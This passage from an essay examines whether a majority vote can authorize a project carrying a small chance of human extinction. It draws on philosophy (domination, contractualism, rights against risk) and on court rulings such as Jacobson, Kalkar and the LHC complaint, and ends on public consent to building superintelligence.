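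Maheshwari and Nyholm look for three features: a difference in power, dependence that the weaker party cannot easily escape, and power that the weaker party does not control. All three are present in the case of the farmer in Peru. She cannot put the country imposing the risk at any comparable risk, she cannot move out of range, and she has no control over the decision. That country would also go unpunished after a catastrophe, because nobody would be left to punish it.

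On this view, she has a complaint even before the vote. Once the country can run the project whenever it likes, she depends on its restraint, and a no vote protects her only until the next vote. Her complaint stands even if the country's own people would face the same danger. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that two drunk drivers who endanger each other are equals, but that each still dominates the other.

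The 136 million people who voted no are in a better position, because they had an equal share in the decision. Some followers of Pettit think that democratic institutions can therefore make laws without dominating anyone. *Domination and democratic legislation* (Ingham and Lovett, 2022) argues instead that giving authority to even a democratic legislature always creates a new source of domination. A vote can make people less dependent on others' goodwill, but anyone the majority can outvote still depends partly on that goodwill.

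Domination explains well what is wrong with a country acting alone, but it is less useful for setting a limit on the danger itself. If the farmer could bring a case to an international court with the power to stop the project, the country would dominate her less. But if the court let the project go ahead, her chance of dying would still be 1 in 100.

### The paralysis problem

A right against every risk seems to lead to the same stalemate as Hansson's universal veto. Such a right would forbid driving, building and even making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and rights theorists have two common responses to it.

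One option is to set a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. Smith describes a game that shows why this is awkward. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. A man takes 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, puts a single bullet in one of them, picks a revolver at random and fires it at a sleeper's head. The chance of killing the sleeper is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but nobody thinks he is allowed to do this for fun.

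In an example from McCarthy, a landowner can dump a poison into a pond he shares with one neighbour, giving her a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or into a river with a million people downstream, giving each of them a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold for a rights violation lies between these figures, only dumping the poison in the pond violates anyone's rights. But if the million risks are independent, dumping it in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody.

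Neither example helps the country much, because a 1 in 100 risk of death is above any seriously proposed threshold. The threshold would matter for a safer project, such as one with a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk might then be too small to count, although the expected number of deaths would be 8,200. A rule based only on each person's risk would treat this project the same as one that exposed a single hiker to the same risk.

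The other response, which McCarthy prefers, keeps the right against every risk but denies that rights are absolute. If you fall ill and can save your life only by taking a stranger's medicine without asking, you may take it, even though you infringe his right. Making toast likewise infringes your neighbour's right against risk, but permissibly. Critics call this the "cheapening of rights", since a right that others may infringe just to make toast is not worth much.

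McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible but playing a very safe game of Russian roulette on someone is not. He says that the player intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast only foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a hungry man with a broken toaster who agrees to play the safe game on a sleeper in exchange for a slice of toast. The man has no wish to endanger anybody, but what he does is hardly any better than what the original player does. The country can likewise say that it wants longer lives and wealth and would gladly have them without the danger, but that does not show that it may impose the danger to get them.

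Smith thinks we should ask how normal a harm would be as well as how probable. A loaded gun that fires is working properly, whereas a toaster that burns down the house next door has malfunctioned. This may distinguish the two cases, but a government should not be able to excuse a 1 in 100 chance of extinction by calling the catastrophe a malfunction.

People who think rights can be permissibly infringed often add that the infringer must compensate the victim. If you break a stranger's fence to rescue a child, you should pay for the fence. When an accident kills someone, the payment goes to the family, which is a poor substitute but still worth something. After an extinction, nobody would be left to order compensation, pay it or receive it.

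Paying everyone in advance would be unaffordable at the prices American regulators use, and someone who refused the bargain but was paid anyway could say that the country had forced her to sell her safety. So even if compensation makes ordinary infringements of rights acceptable, it cannot make imposing existential risk acceptable.

### Steigleder's two kinds of risk

Steigleder answers the paralysis problem by arguing that people also have a right to do some things that endanger others, because forbidding every risk would disproportionately restrict their freedom. He uses "F-risks" (for freedom) to mean the risks that people may generally impose. All others are "W-risks" (for well-being), which nobody may impose without a special reason.

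Some F-risks threaten only mild or replaceable losses. You may go out with a heavy cold, and you may drink coffee over a borrowed book if you can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition that the author dedicated to the owner's grandfather. Other F-risks could kill a single person, but the agent can control them by taking care. Steigleder defends driving and gas stoves on this ground. He classes anything that could kill a great many people as a W-risk, even if it appears controllable, so the country cannot justify such a risk by saying that its engineers are as careful as a good driver.

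His defence of driving isn't entirely convincing. Careful drivers have heart attacks and burst tyres, and he requires only that they be "sufficiently certain" of causing no harm, which looks like a threshold again. But this difficulty concerns where F-risks end, and a 1 in 100 chance of extinction is far from that boundary.

One of the three reasons Steigleder accepts for imposing a W-risk is the explicit, informed and voluntary agreement of the people exposed, which those who refuse have not given. Another is an emergency in which a small risk to some people gives a very good chance of saving others from nearly certain harm. He does not extend the emergency exception to practices that endanger people permanently.

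The third reason might justify the project. A social practice may impose W-risks if it is the only way to prevent greater ones and leaves everyone's rights better protected. For example, criminal courts sometimes convict innocent people, but everyone would be less safe without courts. Steigleder says a practice must not endanger some people just to increase other people's opportunities, so the pursuit of wealth could not justify the project. Extending lives is different because disease threatens everyone. If the project would greatly reduce that threat for every person, its supporters could claim it protects the refusers' rights too.

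They would still have to show that there was no safer way to do it. Steigleder also requires society to insure the people such practices harm, and society could not insure anyone against its own extinction. For catastrophic risks, he recommends special precaution, erring on the side of doing too much to reduce them, unless the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe.

### Justifying the risk to each person

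Contractualists start from what we can justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object only for personal reasons, and nobody may add one person's complaint to another's. If doctors can either save Ann's life or spare any number of people a mild headache, they should save Ann. This sounds promising for someone in a minority, because millions of small benefits to the majority cannot together outweigh her death.

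The difficulty is how to count a death that may never happen. Johann Frick proposed in 2015 that we should look at each person's prospects before anyone acts, which is the *ex ante* view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains it with Frick's example of a million children whom a virus will kill unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save them all but will paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If we cared only about Ann, one of the children, we would give her the second vaccine. The same is true of every other child, so we could tell each of them that we had done what was best for her. Frick would therefore give them all the second vaccine, although about 1,000 will die.

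We can apply the same reasoning to a healthy 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 years and a dying patient with one year left. The table shows how a project with a 1 in 100 chance of killing them would change how many more years each can expect to live.

| Person | Success gives everyone 30 more years | Success gives only the sick 30 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | gains 29.1 years | loses 0.6 years |
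| Dying patient | gains 29.7 years | gains 29.7 years |

If everyone gets the longer life, the ex ante view supports the project. The 20-year-old gains in expectation if success would give her more than about seven extra months, and the patient needs only four extra days. This is a serious argument for the project, and it also applies to the farmer in Peru if she gets the treatment.

But Frick's example is about children, who are too young to decide for themselves. Rüger, who finds the argument seductive but rejects it, asks what we could base our decision on other than Ann's best interest. If Ann is an adult, we could ask her, and in medicine her refusal would settle the matter.

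In the table's second column, the healthy lose about seven months each while the patient gains almost 30 years, so the patient has by far the strongest individual claim. The rule against adding complaints together protected Ann from the crowd of people with headaches, but here it means that the number of healthy people makes no difference, even if there are billions. Taken literally, the ex ante view would let a country risk extinction to cure one patient. Even compared with a newborn who could expect to live 80 years, the patient has the stronger claim until the chance of extinction reaches about 27 per cent.

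A contractualist can avoid this result by counting more than years of life. Aaron James, whose work Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, says that people have a basic interest in controlling which risks they face. The refuser's complaint would then include her loss of control as well as her seven months. It is hard to say how much loss of control should count, but it would have to be worth nearly 30 years of life to outweigh the patient's claim.

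Rüger's own objection is that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist would save her. But if nobody can see into the boxes, each hostage's prospects are better if the villain shoots at the ordinary one, so on the ex ante view you should let that person die. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent. The example does not fit extinction very well, though, because extinction would kill everyone rather than one person.

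The rival *ex post* view is based on how people will actually end up. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally defended this version. With a million children, the risky vaccine will almost certainly leave at least one of them dead, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. On this view, the safe vaccine is therefore the right choice.

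The ex post view may not protect refusers any better. The risky vaccine fares badly on that view because many small, independent risks make it nearly certain that somebody will die. With the project, either everyone dies in a catastrophe or nobody does, so the chance that anybody does is still 1 in 100. The risks of illness are more like the vaccine's. A healthy 20-year-old may have only a small chance of getting a disease that the project would cure, but some 20-year-old certainly will get it. If we discount each outcome by the chance that it will happen to somebody, the ex post view leaves the refuser's complaint as it was and strengthens the complaint of people who will die without the project.

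An ex post contractualist could treat any possible death as if it were certain. The project would then be unjustifiable, but so would most roads and bridges. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), James describes this as a dilemma: contractualists who count actual outcomes can hardly justify the risks of ordinary public policy, but if they count only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their view differs from adding up harms and benefits.

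*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot establish that people harmed by a risky practice should get reasonable compensation. A defender of the project could not promise compensation anyway, but the objection is another reason to doubt that good prospects beforehand are all we owe people.

### People who die waiting

The dying patient can object that refusing the project also lets people die, about 6 million a year if the project would prevent a tenth of all deaths. People make the same argument against delaying advanced AI. The patient has as much right to life as the person who refuses, so it is not obvious why the right of the person who refuses should prevail.

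The usual answer distinguishes between imposing a risk on someone and withholding a benefit from her. Philippa Foot illustrated a similar distinction in 1984 with two cases. In one, rescuers drive past a person in danger because they are hurrying to save five others. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people think the rescuers may drive past the first person but may not drive over the second, although five people live and one dies in both cases. Running the project would be like driving toward the trapped person when the car will probably miss her. Refusing it would leave patients to die of diseases that the refusers did not cause.

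The word "probably" is needed because people do accept some risk to bystanders in an emergency. Steigleder imagines a parent rushing a badly injured child to hospital, and is inclined to think that she may break the speed limit only as far as she can control the extra danger to others. Even an ambulance driver has to keep the danger under control, whereas nobody in the 60 per cent case can control the 1 in 100 chance.

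James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He imagined two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. One drowns the boy in his bath. The other goes in to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems just as bad as the first. But both men wanted the boy dead, and the second could have saved him without danger to anyone. The refusers do not want the patients dead, and they would have to risk their own lives to help.

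Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that even if the distinction between killing and letting die matters for individuals, it does not apply to governments. A government always chooses between policies, and it is responsible for the deaths each policy allows. They are right about a government's duty to care for sick people. But if there were no difference between killing and letting die, a government would be justified in testing dangerous drugs on unwilling citizens whenever the tests saved more people than they killed, and hardly anyone accepts that.

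A ban on the project may also do more than withhold help, since the police might have to stop private engineers from building it for patients willing to pay. Someone who prevents a bystander from throwing a rope to a drowning man has done more than fail to help him. Still, people may sometimes block a rescue that endangers them. If a lifeboat could reach the man only by speeding through a group of swimmers, with a 1 in 100 chance of killing them all, the swimmers could reasonably demand that the crew not take that route.

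Whether waiting is better depends on how long a safe version of the project would take and how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If the safe version were ready in 20 years, about 120 million people would die waiting for it, compared with 82 million expected deaths from going ahead now. Waiting would then be better if causing a death is at least one and a half times as bad as failing to prevent one. If the safe version took 100 years, about 600 million people would die waiting, and causing a death would have to be more than seven times as bad. Someone who thinks of rights as trumps would object to weighing deaths against each other like this, but Dworkin allowed exceptions for catastrophes, and 600 million deaths may well be one.

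The patient can also appeal to the argument about domination. If a single refusal could stop the project, anyone who refused would have power over the patient and would never have to justify how she used it. Someone who cites her right as grounds for blocking the project therefore has some obligation to the people who will die waiting. She could meet part of that obligation by helping to pay for the search for a safer version, even if she doesn't need the treatment herself.

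## What courts have let legislatures impose

People who refuse to accept a risk have sometimes gone to court, usually over a vaccine, a war or a power station. No court has ruled on a project with an admitted 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, so we must reason from cases about smaller dangers.

### Vaccination and conscription

During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused, saying that earlier vaccinations had made him and his son ill. A court fined him five dollars. He appealed to the US Supreme Court, which ruled against him by seven votes to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905).

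Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that liberty under the Constitution does not mean freedom from all restraint, and that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. Some doctors still doubted that vaccination worked, but he thought the legislature should choose between the medical theories. He also refused to let a minority "dominate the majority". But he wrote that courts should strike down a health law that has no real connection with health or that plainly invades basic rights. He also suggested that the vaccination law could not apply to an adult whose condition made vaccination dangerous.

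Supporters of the project in the 60 per cent case could quote much of this. But smallpox was already spreading, it killed about one in six people who caught it in neighbouring Boston, and anyone who refused the vaccine might infect others. The vaccine was also far safer than the project. In the 1960s it killed about one in every million Americans who received it for the first time, and even if the 1902 vaccine was several times as dangerous, the project would be thousands of times more dangerous. Finally, the law did not allow anyone to vaccinate Jacobson by force. He could refuse and pay a five-dollar fine, whereas people who refused the project could not escape it. When the European Court of Human Rights upheld compulsory childhood vaccination in the Czech Republic in 2021, the penalties were also limited to a fine and exclusion from nursery school.

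Harlan remarked that a government may also force a man into the army to risk "being shot down in its defense". The Supreme Court confirmed this unanimously in the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918). Congress had declared war on Germany in 1917 and required men aged 21 to 30 to register for military service. Several men who refused argued that the draft was involuntary servitude, which the Constitution bans along with slavery. Chief Justice Edward White replied that a just government has a duty to its citizens, and that they have a duty in return to fight for it when necessary. He could not see how serving in a war declared by the people's representatives could be servitude.

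About 1 in 40 of the Americans who served in the First World War died, many of them from influenza. The project would expose each person to a smaller risk, so conscription is the more awkward precedent for refusers. But the draft was for a war, not for greater wealth, and it endangered a limited group of young men, so the nation would survive even if many of them died.

The draft also exempted ministers, let members of pacifist churches do noncombatant work, and allowed men with dependants to apply to stay at home. In 1965 and 1970 the Supreme Court extended conscientious objection to people whose deep moral beliefs did not depend on an orthodox belief in God. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that Armenia had violated an objector's freedom of conscience by imprisoning him. The law has therefore moved towards excusing sincere objectors even from military service, which a project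 that endangers everyone could not do for people who object to it.

### The reactor at Kalkar

A nuclear reactor is more like the project, because it brings benefits and its neighbours cannot opt out of the danger. The leading ruling is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 the authorities granted the first part of a licence for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder can produce more plutonium than it consumes, and plutonium is both toxic and usable in bombs. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the licence revoked.

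A local court rejected his claim, but the higher administrative court in Münster was worried about who had agreed to this kind of reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 required builders to take every necessary precaution in the light of current science and technology, but gave no criteria for fast breeders. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, the Münster judges decided in 1977 that licensing fast breeders under this law conflicted with the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. They referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

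Germany's Constitutional Court held that parliament must make the basic decision about whether to use nuclear power, and that a ministry could not make it alone. The court reasoned that the legislature must make the crucial decisions itself when basic rights are at stake, and that using nuclear power has far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. It did not require parliament to decide everything important, because the constitution also gives major decisions to the chancellor and the president, who have democratic legitimacy of their own.

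However, the Court found that parliament had already made this decision by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which also covered fast breeders. Parliament did not have to add a clause accepting the risks. The Court also defended the Act's vague wording, because rigid safety rules would soon be out of date, whereas a reference to current science requires the authorities to demand better protection as knowledge improves.

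This is weak authorization if we think people should agree to a particular risk. Parliament had approved nuclear power in general, and the Act left officials to decide how much danger was acceptable at Kalkar. Courts have sometimes required more since then. In 2021 the German Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament itself must set the total greenhouse gas emissions allowed for given periods and could not merely approve government regulations. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a rule that would have made about 84 million workers get vaccinated or take weekly tests, because Congress had not clearly given the agency that power. A government that relied on an old research law to run the project would probably lose in court on this ground alone.

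### The risk that citizens have to bear

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the farmer could not demand absolute safety. It said that the Act did not allow a reactor to cause damage, but did allow a licence even when nobody could rule out future damage with complete certainty. The probability of damage had to be as low as possible, and the worse the potential accident, the lower it had to be. A law that excluded every danger would forbid most technology, because human knowledge has limits. The Court called the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions a residual risk, and held that every citizen must bear it as part of living in a society that uses technology.

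Residual risk here means the chance that the reactor has a fault nobody has been able to find. A known danger does not qualify just because it is unlikely. If engineers know that a cooling pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and causing a meltdown, they have to fix the pump. In the 60 per cent case, the scientists have found the danger and calculated its size, so the Court's argument about the limits of knowledge does not oblige anyone to bear it.

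The Court admitted that only the future would show whether the breeder was useful or harmful. It left the decision to parliament and the government because judges had no legal criteria for making it better. The politicians would bear the political responsibility, so voters could remove them if they chose badly. They also had a duty to keep looking for dangers and to reconsider the policy if circumstances changed. The Court noted that Kalkar was only a prototype, and that parliament would not decide about using breeders on a large scale until the 1990s at the earliest.

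Political responsibility is a reasonable safeguard for a reactor but not against extinction, which would leave no voters to punish the government. A prototype would also offer no reassurance if the project carries its whole 1 in 100 risk the first time anyone switches it on.

Parliament did reconsider the Kalkar reactor. The Bundestag (1978) had it on its agenda four months after the ruling and later set up a commission of inquiry. The Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) contains separate majority and minority recommendations about starting the reactor.

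After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany's parliament decided to close all of the country's nuclear plants by the end of 2022, and several energy companies challenged the decision in court. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) upheld most of the law but found that it unreasonably prevented two of the companies from using up much of the electricity allowance they had received in 2002. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about 2.4 billion euros. So a majority can withdraw its permission for a dangerous technology, but it may have to compensate people who invested because of that permission.

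### A complaint about the end of the world

In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich asked the German courts to make their government press for a limit on the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva. She feared that the collider would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, perhaps in less than five years. She turned to the German courts because Germany is a member of CERN, the organization that runs the collider. She relied on the duty to protect, a state's legal obligation to guard people's lives against dangers created by others, which German courts derive from the right to life.

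After two lower courts had turned her down, the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) summarizes the reason: she could not explain coherently how the disaster she feared would happen. The full order gives a more detailed account of what someone who predicts the end of the world has to do:

- She must show that there is a danger, and cannot simply demand that the state disprove one.
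- She must answer the arguments against her theory at an adequate scientific level.
- She must not rely on assumptions that contradict well-established knowledge in the field.
- She must describe a chain of events that other people could check independently.

Most physicists thought that any black holes would evaporate at once. There was also evidence that lasting ones would be harmless, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout Earth's history, and dense stars could not exist if such black holes were destructive. Lübbert (2008), writing for the Bundestag's research service in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, also expected no concrete danger. The complainant replied with ideas about "atto-quasars" and superfluidity that, by her own account, nobody had published or even worked out in outline.

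The Federal Constitutional Court said that the size of the disaster the complainant feared did not excuse her from making a coherent case, because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a terrible enough result. It distinguished her complaint from Kalkar, where everybody agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and disagreed only about whether engineers could contain it.

The Constitutional Court did let her complain before a full trial, because if she was right the trial would come too late. Even so, its decision came 17 months after the first court's, and by then the collider had already produced record-breaking collisions, as Cartlidge (2010) notes in *Law and the end of the world*.

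The order would help the refusers in the 60 per cent case much more than it helped her. According to the Court, the state of science and technology must practically rule out a scientific project causing an apocalyptic disaster. If experts discuss a plausible way for such a disaster to happen, or cannot completely rule one out, the state must take suitable precautions and end any part it has in the project. A government that admits to a 1 in 100 chance of extinction could not pass this test, and the Court made no exception for projects that a majority has approved. But three judges set out this test in an order rejecting the complaint, and no court seems to have used it to stop anything.

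The test also depends on whose risk estimate the court accepts. The Court said that the government has to consider every tenable scientific view, but that judges cannot settle scientific controversies themselves. A government would therefore lose if it admitted to a 1 in 100 risk but might win if it had more optimistic experts assess the same project, so it has a strong incentive to choose them.

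The American lawyer Eric Johnson has suggested how judges could check such experts without redoing their physics. According to Cartlidge, Johnson thinks courts should ask whether the underlying theory is settled, whether the reviewers work for the organization they are reviewing, and whether years of work and billions of dollars have made them reluctant to find a problem. All but one of the scientists on CERN's 2003 safety panel came from outside the organization, but only one on its later panel did. Johnson also mentions the 1954 American bomb test Castle Bravo, where physicists overlooked the effect of one form of lithium and underestimated the explosion by a factor of three.

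CERN replied that outside scientists had reviewed its work. John Ellis, a physicist on the later panel, said a court cannot avoid asking whether the science is right. He has a point, because a biased reviewer may still be correct, as the collider's reviewers apparently were. But Johnson's questions could at least help a judge decide when to insist on a second opinion from people with nothing to gain.

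Parliament needs less evidence to restrict a technology than a citizen needs to force it to act. In a November ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld a law that required growers of genetically modified crops to register their fields and set special liability rules. The court reasoned that because scientists could not yet assess the long-term consequences conclusively, the legislature had a particular duty of care, partly out of responsibility for future generations. So a majority could ban a project over a danger that people who refuse consent to it could not yet prove in court.

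### The hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, which let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if nothing else could stop the hijackers from using it to kill people. Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice-president of the Bundestag, challenged this power, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2006.

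One of the Court's reasons was that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use the armed forces inside the country in this way. Lepsius points out in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* that the judges could have stopped there. But parliament could have solved that problem by amending the constitution, so they also considered the passengers' right to life and their human dignity. No majority in Germany, however large, can amend the constitution in a way that violates human dignity.

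The Court held that the Act treated the passengers as part of a weapon. The Act counted their deaths as unavoidable damage, which turned people into things and denied them the protection the law owed them. The decision would be different if only the hijackers were on board, because they are responsible for the danger.

The Court also rejected the argument that people who board a plane implicitly agree to let the state shoot it down if hijackers seize it. It called this an unrealistic fiction, which is close to Hume's answer about the man on the ship. It made no difference that the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows. Supporters of the project who say the state has a duty to protect the sick would face the same restriction.

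The judges did not decide whether people might have to give up their lives to defeat an attack meant to destroy the whole political order. A legislature might therefore be able to require that sacrifice in an emergency like the comet, but not for a project that would make people richer. In 2012 the Court gave the armed forces a limited role against catastrophic attacks inside Germany, but it did not reverse its ruling about innocent passengers.

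### Certain death for a few and a small chance for all

Under Kalkar, parliament may permit a reactor that endangers thousands of people, but under the aircraft ruling it may not have a plane carrying 200 people shot down to save thousands. The usual explanation for the difference is that the missile would certainly kill particular people whom the state had targeted, while a reactor probably kills nobody and its builders hope that it never will. German law does not allow the state to kill innocent people deliberately, however many others that would save. When a court assesses a dangerous technology, however, the number of people at risk does matter, because a worse possible accident has to be less likely.

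The Aviation Security Act also let pilots force a hijacked plane off course and fire warning shots. The Court left these powers in place, although both carry some risk to the passengers. A warning shot with a 1 in 100 chance of bringing the plane down might still be acceptable if it were the passengers' best hope, but it would be outrageous to fire the same shot to test a profitable new gun.

German criminal law also treats some risk-taking that causes death as intentional killing. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the murder conviction of a man who had raced another driver through central Berlin at night and killed a 69-year-old in a third car. He had not wanted anyone to die, but he recognized that his driving could kill someone and accepted that. It is debatable whether a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone is high enough for this kind of intent, but a lack of malice would not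 be a complete defence.

The law distinguishes certain death from a chance of death, but the difference gets smaller when a government knows the odds and takes the risk anyway. In the 60 per cent case, the country has treated the refusers' possible deaths as acceptable in exchange for longer lives and greater wealth, much as the Act treated the passengers' deaths as unavoidable damage. The government could reply that the refusers, unlike the passengers, will share the benefits, and that it hopes they live. A court might accept this and decide that the project does not violate human dignity. The project would still have to pass the test from the collider case, and a 1 in 100 chance of extinction is far from practically excluded.

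### Majorities and human rights

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered how far a vote can excuse a government. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which brings more of the heatwaves that kill many old people. By 16 votes to one, the Court found that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life, which it said includes protection from serious effects of climate change. Switzerland had missed its past emissions targets and had not worked out how much it could still emit.

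In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a new climate law in a referendum, which left a gap in the country's plans. The Court accepted that judges cannot replace legislatures, and it gave states wide discretion over how to cut emissions. But it said that "democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority of the electorate" and its representatives when that will disregards the rule of law. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament responded by declaring that the country was already doing enough.

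The sentence about majorities helps refusers, but the ruling is about failing to reduce a danger and sets no limit on the danger a state may create. It also protects only people within a state's jurisdiction. On the same day, the Court rejected a complaint by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries because they were not within those countries' jurisdiction. By that reasoning, the farmer in Peru could not complain to the Court about a project in Europe.

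Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, got a little further in Germany when he sued the energy company RWE over its share of the warming that threatened to make a glacial lake flood his town. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm accepted that a company could in principle be liable for damage its emissions cause on another continent. But it dismissed his claim because it considered the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years, about 1 in 100, too low. German law requires a lower probability when the potential harm is worse. The same odds could therefore be too low for a claim about a house and a fairly shallow flood, and far too high in the 60 per cent case.

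The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 experts that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes a wider view. The covenant forbids states to take life arbitrarily, even in an emergency. In General Comment 36 (2018), the committee says that a state's duties extend to people abroad if its activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. This would include the farmer. The committee also says that a state can violate the right to life by failing to deal with a foreseeable threat even if nobody dies, and that killing can be arbitrary even if domestic law permits it. On this view, a state could not fully answer the refusers by pointing out that nobody died or that a valid referendum approved the risk.

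General Comment 36 also says that threatening or using weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life, because such weapons kill indiscriminately and on a catastrophic scale. It tells states not to develop, test or stockpile them. The danger from the project would be just as indiscriminate and even larger, so the committee would have little reason to judge it much more leniently, even though the project is not a weapon and nobody intends it to kill. The committee's comments carry weight but do not bind states, and the nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons.

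The International Court of Justice never decided whether France's nuclear tests were lawful. In July 2025, it advised unanimously that states must take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that fails to do so may owe compensation. Peru could use similar reasoning against the project but, as with the other legal remedies, it would have to do so before the catastrophe.

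### What winning in court proves

A government can win a lawsuit over the project without the court approving the project, though it will probably claim approval if it wins. Cartlidge reports that a Swiss suit against the collider failed because CERN has legal immunity, and one in Hawaii failed because the court had no jurisdiction. Neither court ruled on whether the collider was safe or whether anyone was entitled to run it.

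A government can also win because the judges think the decision belongs to politicians, as in the Kalkar case. Such a ruling settles who may decide without showing that the decision is right. If politicians then cite the ruling to defend their choice, the judges and politicians are relying on each other, and neither has answered the people who refuse the risk.

Even a court that examines the moral question can get it badly wrong. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had labelled feeble-minded, under a law its elected legislature had passed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the nation could already ask its best citizens for their lives in war and, citing *Jacobson*, that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilization. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such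 laws.

A government whose project survives a serious court hearing still has a better claim to have taken its critics into account than one that avoids the courts. At Kalkar, a farmer who had no hope of outvoting the supporters of nuclear power made the state explain itself to judges who did not have to face voters.

Being allowed to build something is also not a reason to use it. The Kalkar reactor was ready in the mid-1980s, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against it and held up the operating licence. The federal government abandoned the reactor in 1991, after it had cost about seven billion marks and produced no electricity.

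## Whether anyone has authorized the risk from advanced AI

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most intellectual tasks. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think it might kill everyone. Unlike in the 60 per cent case, where one country held a vote and its voters knew the odds, no country has held a vote on superintelligence and nobody knows how likely it is to kill everyone.

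### The complaint about consent

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity as a whole should decide deliberately whether to build such systems, instead of leaving the decision to a race between companies and nations. He writes in a note that the discussion sidelines nearly all of humanity, and calls this "deeply wrong".

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites his essay under a stronger subtitle than its real one. The cited subtitle is "ASI without humanity's consent is theft", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, while the real one is about closing "the gates" to superintelligence. Theft is also a poor name for the wrong, because a thief takes something from you, whereas people who survive a gamble with their lives may have lost nothing and can still object to it. The forum essay *AGI deployment as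 an act of aggression* makes a better comparison, describing AI developers as betting with other people's lives, including those of people who have never heard of AI.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, accuses the companies of hypocrisy as well. Their leaders promise that superintelligence will strengthen democracy, but they never asked the public whether to build it. Torres recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* that the company planned to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, but OpenAI never held the elections. Altman had also said that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him.

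Torres also compares the companies to a fertilizer maker in Toronto whose new compound might blow up North America, and to a restaurant chain whose burgers might kill everyone who eats them. The fertilizer is the closer comparison, because people could avoid the risk from the burgers by not eating them.

Aguirre also runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies. On 22 October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hardin (2026) writes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the ban should be lifted only once most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists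 Steve Bannon as a signatory. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and Rost gives a later figure of over 133,000.

The second condition makes public support necessary for superintelligence, but the statement does not specify which public or how strong its support must be. If 70 per cent of Americans came to favour superintelligence, an American government might claim to have met the condition, although the farmer in Peru would have had no say. The statement also does not say that public support would be enough to bind people who still refused. In *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of his own essay, Aguirre says that people could decide to go further after strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue", but such a dialogue might end without any agreement.

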